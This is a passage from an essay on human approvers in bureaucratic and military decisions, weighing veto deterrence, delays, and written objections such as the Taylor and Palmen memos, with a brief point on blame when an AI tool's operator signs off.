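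In principle, deterrence is the strongest argument for giving approvers a veto. An official who wants something plainly wrongful, and who needs five signatures from people who might each refuse one time in ten, has a 41% chance of being blocked and perhaps exposed, so he may decide not to ask. The veto would then have worked without anyone using it. But it would also go unused if every approver were too afraid to refuse, and nobody could tell from the number of vetoes which had happened.

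How much a delay helps depends on the action. A day's delay in a detention case gives a lawyer time to get to court, and a few minutes' delay in Kabul might have given someone time to see a child. But if the superior knows all the facts and is willing to wait, a delay only postpones the action.

The Australian and Dutch cases are good evidence that objectors make useful witnesses. Because Taylor and Palmen put their warnings in writing, senior officials couldn't plausibly say that nobody had told them. A written warning might make a superior more careful, at least if he expects an inquiry.

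A human approver can also protect the people above her from blame. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". If the operator has three minutes, an old database and no power to stop anything, her signature mostly gives investigators somebody to blame. She would be safer with a written objection, so she has reason to write one even when she expects to be overruled.

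Witnesses' evidence also tends to come out late. Palmen's memo took about three and a half years to become public, while the parents were still repaying money or fighting demands for it, unaware that the authority's own lawyer agreed with them. A rule sending her objection to the ombudsman within a week would not have given her a veto, but the parents might have had the memo in time for their appeals.
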